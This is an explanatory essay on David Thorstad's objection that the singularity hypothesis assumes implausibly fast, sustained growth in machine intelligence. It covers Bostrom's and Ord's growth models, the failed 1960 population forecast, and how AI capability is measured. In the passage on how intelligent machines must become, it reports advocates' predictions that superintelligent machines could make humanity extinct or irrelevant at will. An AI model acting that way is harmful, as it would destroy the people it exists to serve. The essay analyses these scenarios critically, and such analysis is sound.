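# Growth-rate objections to the singularity hypothesis

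## The singularity hypothesis and the objection to its growth claims

The singularity hypothesis holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can improve AI will set off sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence, ending in a break in human history, with machines far more intelligent than any person. The term predates this argument. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) recounts that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 of a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea, and Kurzweil forecast that the singularity would arrive around 2045.

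Many critics have doubted that machines could be intelligent in the required sense. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues instead that the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow faster, and for longer, than anyone has given good reason to expect. He thinks this objection is important because the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity starts from the singularity hypothesis, and because the hypothesis helped to move charitable money from global health towards AI risk.

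### Good's argument and its missing premise

The statistician I. J. Good gave the hypothesis its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would need to invent only the first ultraintelligent machine, since ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

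The argument relies on repetition, which Good left implicit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes one AI system creating a second, which creates a third, with each better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It need not involve a program rewriting its own files, since Ord also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system. He includes loops in which people still do almost all of the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

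Good's premises imply that each machine can build a better one, but they don't specify how much better or how long the building takes, so they are compatible with self-improvement that levels off. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 1 builds a successor with 1.5, which builds one with 1.75, and so on, each gain half the size of the last. Walsh uses a series of this kind to show that a system could improve itself for ever without more than doubling its intelligence. Thorstad attacks the further premise about the rate of growth that Good needed to reach an explosion.

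### How quantities grow

Steady absolute growth adds the same amount each year, as in 1, 2, 3, while steady proportional growth multiplies by the same factor each year, as in 1, 2, 4. Unless otherwise specified, a growth rate is the proportional change per unit of time. A quantity growing at a constant rate always takes the same time to double, and this doubling time is about 35 years at 2 percent a year.

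Thorstad shows that steady proportional growth can be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Growing by three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, takes almost exactly ten doublings. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow that much, and even if it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years.

The table below shows three hypothetical quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5. The linear one gains 0.2 every year, the exponential one doubles every five years, and the hyperbolic one equals 10/(10 − *t*) in year *t*.

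| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 50 | 11 | 1,024 | none |

For the first five years, an observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell the three quantities apart, and halfway through that period the hyperbolic quantity is the lowest. But their growth rates already differ. The linear quantity's rate falls from 20 percent a year at the start to 10 percent in year 5, because it adds the same 0.2 each year to a growing total. The exponential quantity's rate stays at about 14 percent. The hyperbolic quantity's rate rises from 10 percent to 20 percent by year 5 and to 100 percent by year 9.

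Ord derives all these patterns from one equation. Let *A* stand for the capability of an AI system, and suppose that it changes at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* *A*^*p*

where *k* is a constant and the exponent *p* expresses how strongly present capability feeds further growth. If *p* is 0, capability has no effect on its own growth, and the result is a straight line. If *p* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. Any fixed *p* above 1 gives a hyperbola. (The hyperbola in the table has *p* = 2 and *k* = 0.1.) Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential.

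A hyperbola of this sort has a finite-time singularity, a definite date at which the quantity goes to infinity. In the table, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first ten years. The hypothesis does not depend on anything real becoming infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects that. Modellers typically assume that their equation will stop matching reality some time before the critical date, but it could still describe an enormous rise in capability until then.

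The phrase "accelerating growth" is thus ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since each year adds more than the last, but its proportional rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the proportional rate also rises without bound, so the growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Writers on the singularity disagree about which they mean. Walsh defines the technological singularity by exponential growth and observes that many proponents argue for nothing more. Thorstad reads most authors as committed to faster growth, usually hyperbolic, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model. A defender who needs only exponential growth has much less to prove, provided the doubling time is short.

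### Thorstad's objection

Earlier philosophical critics mostly denied either that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion that applies to machines or that machines would reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad has some sympathy with these doubts, but for the sake of argument he accepts both of the claims the critics denied. This makes his position harder to overturn through ordinary progress in AI. A machine that matched the best human researchers would refute the people who said it could not happen, but it would not refute Thorstad, because he disputes what comes afterwards.

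He takes the hypothesis to have three parts: a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. The growth must also be sustained, since a short burst would not make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He sets aside some weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously.

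He offers five reasons to doubt the growth claim. Sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the same research effort produces less and less progress. A single bottleneck, one part of the process that resists acceleration, can slow the whole process. Finite resources and the laws of physics limit how long improvement can continue. Finally, intelligence grows less than proportionally with the things that have grown fast, such as processing speed and memory.

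Thorstad offers these reasons to place a burden of proof on advocates of an explosion, not to claim that one is physically impossible. He then argues that two leading advocates have not met that burden. David Chalmers claimed in 2010 that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and Bostrom argued in 2014 that improvement would stay easy while the effort behind it grew. Thorstad concludes that nobody should currently place substantial confidence in the hypothesis.

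Opponents of this argument can contest its five reasons one by one, argue that the worrying scenarios need less growth than Thorstad supposes, or bring evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom did not have. New evidence deserves attention because the two defences that Thorstad examines date from 2010 and 2014, before there was much AI-assisted AI research to measure.

### From "implausible" to "undersupported"

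The objection exists in two versions under the same title. Thorstad (2022) released the first in November 2022 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version online in May 2024 and included it in its 2025 volume. Both versions give the same five reasons, but Thorstad softened his wording in the revision. He described the hypothesis's growth assumptions as "implausible" in the 2022 abstract and "undersupported" in the published one. His stated strategy changed from "denying" these assumptions to "questioning" them, and the "very low credence" he recommended became "low credence".

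In his 2022 working paper, Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. He also cited a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Over half of the respondents gave a weakened form of the intelligence-explosion argument a probability above 40 percent. In the published text, Thorstad kept the remark about the hypothesis and added that others may disagree.

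Calling the growth assumptions "undersupported" instead of "implausible" is a concession, because it no longer implies that they are probably false. It means only that their defenders have not made the case for them. The assumptions could still be true, and someone could still make that case. But Thorstad continues to treat the singularity hypothesis as improbable, and he explains in a footnote that by an extraordinary claim he means an implausible one, with a low probability before the evidence comes in.

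The published argument therefore depends heavily on Thorstad's principle about extraordinary claims. If the hypothesis merely lacked support, it might be reasonable to suspend judgment. To justify low credence, Thorstad needs the hypothesis to start out improbable, either because such growth is so unusual or because the other four reasons count directly against it.

### Forerunners and replies

Parts of the objection are older than Thorstad's paper. In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil's forecast with what they called the "complexity brake". They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so progress towards understanding cognition slows down. This resembles Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find. But according to AI Impacts' *Allen,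 The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen wanted to show that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, whereas Thorstad is willing to grant the arrival of human-level AI. Theodore Modis (2012), whom Thorstad cites, warned that a rapidly growing quantity often flattens out, so anyone who extends the steep part of the curve will overshoot.

Walsh, a computer scientist, came closest to Thorstad's position. He expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but denied that runaway growth would follow. He cited diminishing returns and limits, and also argued that being good at a task differs from being able to improve at it. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had made machines better at recognising speech and images, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself. Ord lists more recent AI systems that have found better optimisation methods for training neural networks,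 designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. He calls these minor examples of partial automation. They weaken Walsh's claim that people make all the improvements, but they don't affect his point about diminishing returns.

The most direct reply is *Rebooting the Singularity*, in which the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answer recent philosophical critics. They split the hypothesis into a weak and a strong version, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety but faces much less compelling objections. They also defend the strong version with empirical evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which strong growth would occur.

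Thorstad leaves some room for the weak version. He allows that declining research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge; he is objecting to claims of growth across many orders of magnitude. The five reasons do not settle whether a more modest acceleration should worry people nearly as much.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has results that help both sceptics and defenders of the singularity hypothesis. He shows that growth towards a finite-time singularity is harder to achieve than recent economic models would suggest. It requires the generation time, the time one full round of improvement takes from an AI system to its improved successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, for example, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so capability remains finite on that date however large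 the gain per round becomes. Ord also proves that growth can be super-exponential without a singularity. If capability grows at the rate *A* log *A*, for example, it outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. Ruling out a singularity therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, with the stress on "probably".

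## How fast and how long intelligence would have to grow

An intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow quickly, keep growing, and end up far above the human level. Thorstad treats defenders of the singularity hypothesis as committed to demanding claims about all three, so his objection is weaker against those who claim less.

### Speed, and Bostrom's model

Thorstad's figures of 350 years and 20 years for a thousandfold gain depend entirely on the doubling times he chose. Intelligence would grow a thousandfold in five years if it doubled every six months, and in 18 months if it doubled every 55 days. But a defender of the singularity hypothesis would have to explain why the doubling time should be that short. Hyperbolic models provide an explanation, in which the doubling time starts at an ordinary length and shrinks as the system takes over more of the work of improving itself.

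Thorstad's main example is the model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives its basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The equation can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how both terms behave.

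Bostrom supposes that constant human effort alone would double the system's capability every 18 months. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom takes this from the historical record, and Thorstad objects that the effort behind that record was rising. Each doubling is a larger absolute gain than the last, so for constant effort to keep doubling intelligence at regular intervals, recalcitrance must halve with each doubling.

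The system then adds effort of its own, in proportion to its intelligence. Let *I* stand for intelligence, and set *I* = 1 at the moment when the system contributes as much effort as the people do. Total effort is 1 + *I*, recalcitrance is 1/(*kI*), and the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *k* *I* (1 + *I*)

where *t* is in months and *k* is (ln 2)/18, the value that makes human effort alone produce a doubling every 18 months. The solution is

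*I*/(1 + *I*) = ½ × 2^(*t*/18)

The left side stays below 1 for any finite *I*, but the right side reaches 1 at month 18, so intelligence must go to infinity then. The table compares this with what the people would have achieved without the system's help.

| Month | People alone | People and system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| 17 | 1.9 | 25 |
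| 17.9 | 2.0 | 260 |
| 18 | 2 | no finite value |

The first doubling takes about 7.5 months, as Thorstad reports. He also repeats a figure of 17.9 months for the thousandfold gain, which is slightly early. The equation gives 17.97 months, less than a day before the singularity.

The rapid growth in this model comes mostly from falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed at its starting value and everything else were the same, the equation would be d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*), which has no singularity. The first doubling would take 10.5 months, not much longer than before, but a thousandfold gain would take more than 13 years. If recalcitrance rose as the system improved, growth would be slower still. Bostrom's result therefore requires both that an AI system contribute to its own improvement and that improvements keep getting easier to find. Thorstad expects improvements to get harder to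 find as research continues.

Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and did not present the model as a forecast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which shares many of his worries about AI, defended him on this point against a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes the passage in which Bostrom states that his curve has a singularity at 18 months. Bostrom immediately adds that "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant" would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The word "constant" is puzzling, because his figures require recalcitrance to fall.

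Bostrom's forecast is looser than his hyperbolic model. He calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence "fast" if it takes minutes to days, "moderate" if it takes months or years, and "slow" if it takes decades or centuries. MIRI reads him as holding that a fast or moderate transition is likely, and Thorstad reads him as holding that it is highly likely. A moderate transition may last several years, so exponential growth with a short doubling time could produce one, and the forecast does not require hyperbolic growth. The doubling time would have to be shorter than the 18 months Bostrom started from, because at that pace a thousandfold gain takes 15 years.

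### Duration, and the population forecast of 1960

Hyperbolic growth is especially sensitive to stopping early. If Bostrom's curve stopped at month 17 of 18, intelligence would have grown only 25-fold, whereas an exponential curve due to reach a thousandfold gain at month 18 would already have reached about 680-fold. Anyone who relies on hyperbolic growth for a thousandfold gain therefore has to show that the acceleration would continue almost to the end.

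Thorstad uses human population as a cautionary example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They had fitted a growth equation to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in the best fit, population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its square. This is the case *p* = 2 in Ord's equation, and Bostrom's model approaches the same form once the system's own effort far exceeds the human effort.

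The population model relied on a similar feedback loop. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were unusual because they could communicate, cooperate and form groups. A larger population could therefore cope better with its environment and grow even faster.

The date has now passed. On a curve of this kind, population doubles every time the remaining time halves. World population was about 4 billion in 1975, so it should have reached roughly 8 billion in 2001, 16 billion in 2014 and 32 billion in 2020. The Hungarian news site Origo reports in *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) that, under the latest United Nations projections, population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline. Thorstad used the 2019 projections, which had population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100, so the newer figures support his argument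 slightly better.

The forecast did well for a long time before it failed. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK reports that the equation was closer than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it only around 1993. But the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), places the peak of the growth rate in the early 1960s. The acceleration had thus ended within a few years of the forecast, while the total stayed near or above the curve for another three decades. For AI, too, a close match between a measure of capability and an accelerating curve would be weak evidence that the acceleration was continuing, and it would be better to watch the growth rate.

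The loop broke at a point the modellers had not considered. Origo explains that population had been growing because medicine, hygiene and food production kept more children alive, but once fewer children died, families had fewer children. The spread of contraception and the move to cities made families smaller still.

AI has no obvious counterpart to this, since a company whose systems are getting better at research has good reason to build more of them. A defender of the singularity hypothesis can fairly reply that we can infer little from the end of one acceleration about when a different one would end. But Thorstad needs only the claim that we can't infer from past acceleration that it will last. Pointing to a plausible mechanism behind the curve doesn't help much either, because von Foerster had one too.

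Von Foerster also resembles Bostrom in having published a date for a singularity while expecting reality to depart from the equation first. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that he did not really believe the human race would multiply to infinity. This expectation protects both men from the charge of predicting something absurd, but it means they have to show when the departure would happen. An equation that holds until month 17.97 gives a thousandfold gain, while one that holds until month 12 gives a gain of less than fourfold.

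### Height

Thorstad relies on advocates' writings for how intelligent machines must become. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at "2–3 orders of magnitude greater than the human level", which takes between seven and ten doublings. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. That gap is enormous, but the comparison doesn't give a ratio to use in a growth equation.

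Thorstad introduces these passages when he asks how much more intelligent than people a machine would have to be to do what some advocates predict. They expect superintelligent machines to be able to turn every living person into a digital simulation, or to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. He answers that most advocates imagine a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This is a fair report of what they imagine, but it doesn't show that a smaller lead would be insufficient. Someone could accept the predicted break in history and deny that it requires a thousandfold gain.

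The requirement that intelligence grow a great deal may also be easier to meet if speed counts as intelligence. MIRI describes a small community of AI scientists whose only advantage over human scientists is that they think a million times faster, so they could do about 2,700 years' worth of thinking in a day. By this measure they would be a million times as intelligent as people, even though each of their thoughts might be no better than a human scientist's. MIRI concedes that they would sometimes have to wait for the physical world, for example if a discovery required a large particle accelerator, but they would still have an immense lead over human scientists.

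The hypothesis Thorstad criticises also combines different people's views. The 18-month singularity is Bostrom's, while the comparison with mice comes from Chalmers, who according to Thorstad modelled the explosion with exponential growth. Thorstad allows for this by attributing to the hypothesis "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth". A defender can therefore reject hyperbolic growth and still hold the hypothesis, but would have to accept that growth lasts a long time and that intelligence rises as high as the hypothesis claims.

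### What defenders claim now

Recent defenders often make weaker claims. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson describe the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. That description doesn't mention a thousandfold gain or a finite-time singularity. Their strong version of the hypothesis adds strong assumptions about growth, of the kind Thorstad attacks, but their weak version doesn't.

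In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid increase in AI capabilities that results when AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends the idea that recursive self-improvement may quickly bring changes that matter for safety, but calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable".

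Some work still uses "singularity" in its mathematical sense. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines an AI singularity as capability going to infinity in finite time. It offers this as a definition, not a prediction, and looks for the conditions that would separate runaway growth from growth that stays in check. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) had already advised reading the term loosely, as a point where our models stop working.

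The most specific of the newer claims are about the size and speed of a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with the stock of chips held fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, into less than one year. They put the probability of compressing more than ten years into less than one at about 20 percent. They calculated these probabilities by running a model many times, drawing its uncertain quantities at random from ranges they thought reasonable.

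These are finite claims, and the more probable one is modest by Thorstad's standards. A year of progress at a steady three and a half times the recent pace would satisfy it, even if progress slowed afterwards. On Bostrom's curve, by contrast, most of the growth happens in the final weeks and depends on the acceleration not stopping early.

The estimate for ten years of progress is closer to Thorstad's target, but converting these forecasts into Thorstad's terms requires choosing a measure of capability and knowing how fast it had been growing. If the measure had been doubling every year, three years of progress would be an eightfold gain and ten years would be about a thousandfold gain, the three orders of magnitude that Thorstad uses. If it had been growing tenfold every year, three years would already be a thousandfold gain.

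The forecast depends on an uncertain estimate of how far AI software could improve before reaching its limits. The estimated range came from interviews with various people about how much more efficient than the brain AI could become. When a reader objected that the range was too narrow, one of the authors agreed and accepted that a wider one would make really dramatic explosions more probable. The 20 percent estimate may therefore be too low by the authors' own reasoning, though the correction relies on guesses about distant limits that he calls especially speculative.

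Thorstad therefore argues against only part of the view now defended. He described Bostrom and Chalmers accurately enough, except that he treated an illustrative equation as more important to Bostrom's case than it was, and the strong version still has defenders who support it with evidence he did not examine. A 20 percent probability of ten years of progress in one year is also hard to reconcile with the low credence he recommends, at least where ten years of progress would mean a thousandfold gain. But he does not directly address the claim that Davidson and Houlden think more likely than not. Some of his reasons are much weaker against that claim, because a burst lasting less than a year may end well before physical limits matter. His point about bottlenecks is weakened much less, since a part of the research process that is hard to speed up could slow progress from the first month.

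## Whether the growth of machine intelligence can be measured

To say that intelligence has doubled, we need a scale on which ratios are meaningful. Ratios of Celsius or Fahrenheit temperatures aren't, because each scale puts its zero at an arbitrary point. When a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the number doubles, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36 percent. Ratios of lengths or durations stay the same when the units change, because zero means none of the quantity.

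Much of the dispute over the singularity assumes that intelligence, like length, can be measured on a scale with meaningful ratios. Thorstad's thousandfold gain and Bostrom's doubling in 7.5 months both presuppose such a scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord describes two obstacles to finding one. First, people disagree about which abilities count as intelligence. Second, even if they could rank every AI system from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide what number to give each system. He thinks far fewer people have noticed the second obstacle.

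### Which abilities count

AI researchers mostly avoid defining intelligence. They test systems on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks, and report the share of tasks each system gets right. Anyone who wants a single ranking must then decide how much each ability counts. A system that is better than another at programming but worse at interpreting images can rank above or below it, depending on that decision.

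The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure instead how efficiently a system acquires skills. As Thorstad summarises it, the definition covers a range of tasks and allows for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise to the new tasks. Suppose two programs learn to play a game equally well, one from a thousand practice games and the other from a million. They get the same score on a benchmark, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A developer who raised a system's scores by training it on a hundred times as much data might have made it more capable without making it more intelligent in this sense.

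It is also unclear whether greater speed counts as greater intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that a rapid increase in computing power would be a speed explosion but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the only change they notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If it speeds up only the programs, they can think for longer about each thing they observe, and their decisions should improve. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. MIRI's imaginary scientists are a million times as intelligent as people only if a gain in speed counts as an equal gain in intelligence.

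Some recent economic models of AI research avoid these questions by measuring computational efficiency. If a system becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI labour, so the ratio has a clear meaning. But Ord points out that these are models of an efficiency or labour explosion, and that nobody has yet used them to model an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

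### Chess and the choice of numbers

In chess, people broadly agree on what to measure, since better players win more often. An Elo rating predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. Ord explains that it is really the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If one player has three times the strength of another, the odds of winning are 3 to 1. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

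difference in Elo = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of strengths)

The table below follows a hypothetical program that gains 100 Elo points every year. Its strength starts at 1, and the last column shows how often it would beat its year-0 version, ignoring draws.

| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Wins against year-0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
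| 12 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same progress, but the Elo rating rises linearly, the strength grows exponentially at 78 percent a year, and the share of wins levels off. A believer in accelerating progress could cite the strength and a sceptic could cite the share of wins, and both figures would be correct. Ord criticises papers that describe chess AI as improving only linearly, because they could equally well have called the improvement exponential.

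Percentage gains in an Elo rating are meaningless because they depend on where the scale starts. The program's first gain of 100 points is 5 percent of 2,000, but it would be 3.3 percent if the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, which would not change any predictions. Ratios of strength can be interpreted, because they give the odds. But odds of 1,000 to 1 mean only that one program almost always beats another, and they don't show that the winner is a thousand times as intelligent, even at chess.

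### What the choice of scale cannot change

Ord shows which conclusions about growth still hold when the scale of measurement changes. Let *A* be a measure of capability and let *B* be its natural logarithm. Then the rate of change of *B* is the rate of change of *A* divided by *A*, which gives the following results.

| Rate of change of *A* | Growth of *A* | Rate of change of *B* | Growth of *B* |
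|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | exponential | 1 | linear |
| *A* log *A* | super-exponential, no singularity | *B* | exponential |
| *A*² | hyperbolic, with a singularity | *e*^*B* | slower than any hyperbola, with a singularity |

In the middle row, growth is super-exponential on one scale and exponential on the other, so asking whether intelligence is growing super-exponentially makes no sense without naming the scale.

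The singularity in the last row remains after the change. For example, the hyperbola 10/(10 − *t*) reaches 10 in year 9, 100 in year 9.9 and 1,000 in year 9.99. Its base-10 logarithm reaches only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it too passes every finite level before year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If one of two similar measures has a finite-time singularity, so does the other.

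The same holds when Ord models self-improvement as a series of separate rounds. A singularity then also requires the length of the rounds to shrink rapidly towards zero, but that length is measured in days or months, so it doesn't depend on how anyone measures intelligence.

This result matters little in practice, because the singularity hypothesis doesn't require anything to become infinite. It requires growth to be very fast for a while, or to carry machines far beyond people, and descriptions such as "faster than exponential" or "a thousandfold" depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Over any finite stretch, we can turn a steadily rising curve into a straight line by relabelling its levels. As Ord points out, measurements over a finite stretch also can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on how growth would continue at all the higher levels.

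### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

One measure of a system can go to infinity while another stays finite. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of its steps right in year 0 and improves by one percentage point a year, reaching 100 percent in year 10. The average number of steps up to its first mistake is 1 divided by the error rate. That average is 10 in year 0, 20 in year 5, 100 in year 9, 1,000 in year 9.9 and infinite in year 10.

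These numbers are exactly ten times the hyperbola 10/(10 − *t*). The finite-time singularity is real on this scale, but the system merely stops making mistakes in year 10. Ord compares it to the singularity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's equations, which physicists took decades to recognise as a product of his coordinates.

Hutter uses chess to show that whether intelligence explodes can depend on the scale used to measure it. Perfect play exists in principle, so he gives it an intelligence of 1 and imagines programs that approach it, with intelligence *I* = *t* at each time *t* < 1. Intelligence doesn't explode on this scale because it stays below 1. If we measure it as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the programs keep the same order, but their scores go to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a tiny step towards perfect play makes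 a program only a tiny bit more intelligent.

The measure of general intelligence that Hutter favours also runs from 0 to 1. It averages how well an agent can expect to do across all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. A system that starts above 0.001 can't improve a thousandfold on this scale, whatever it learns to do. Hutter doesn't treat this limit as a refutation of the singularity hypothesis. People may stand so low on the scale that there is enormous room above them, and a minute advantage might decide who wins a competition, as a split second does in a race. Choosing a bounded or unbounded scale doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

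The time horizon, a widely used measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes. Because durations have a true zero, it makes sense to say that a time horizon has doubled, but it doesn't follow that the system has become twice as intelligent.

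A simple model shows how reliability affects the time horizon. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of ruining its work during each hour of a task, with hours again measured in human working time.

| Chance of failure per hour | Success at one-hour tasks | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 99% | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 hours |

The time horizon grows more than a hundredfold while success at one-hour tasks rises by about ten percentage points. As the chance of failure approaches zero, the time horizon goes to infinity. Real systems don't fail at a constant rate, but Ord draws the same conclusion about METR's measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at the kinds of routine professional computer work in the test. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or need far more data than a person to learn something new.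 Another system might solve much harder computer problems with much less computing power.

Ord extends the warning to effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a program can check. If systems stopped improving at everything else, effective compute could go to infinity while they remained worse than people at some intellectual work. An economic model with a singularity in efficiency therefore doesn't show that machines would surpass people at everything.

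### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because systems go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 92 percent on a test of school mathematics and 1 percent on a mock mathematics competition. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 91 percent on the mock competition. The school test could show little of this improvement, because GPT-4's score was already close to the maximum.

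The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each AI model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which expresses how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that have never taken the same one.

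Scores depend only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the zero is arbitrary, and so is the unit. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one benchmark. For the published index, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-5 scores about 66 percent higher than GPT-4 on the original scale and about 19 percent higher on the index, but neither percentage is meaningful because both depend on where the zero is set.

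Epoch AI warns that a score has no meaning by itself and is useful only for comparing models. Treating a steeper trend as faster progress assumes that equal steps in *C* are equal steps in capability, so that a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The test results can't establish that. We could replace *C* with a strength equal to *e*^*C*, rewrite the formula to match, and predict exactly the same test results. Linear growth in *C* would then become exponential growth in strength, as in chess.

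Measurements of real systems show the same ambiguity. Ho and colleagues found that *C* rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which accounted for 85 percent of the variation among models. They estimated in 2025 that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units of *C* a year, which is linear growth, but by their conversion the same progress multiplied the time horizon by about 7.6 every year, which is exponential. If *C* began to rise faster, the time horizon would double in less time.

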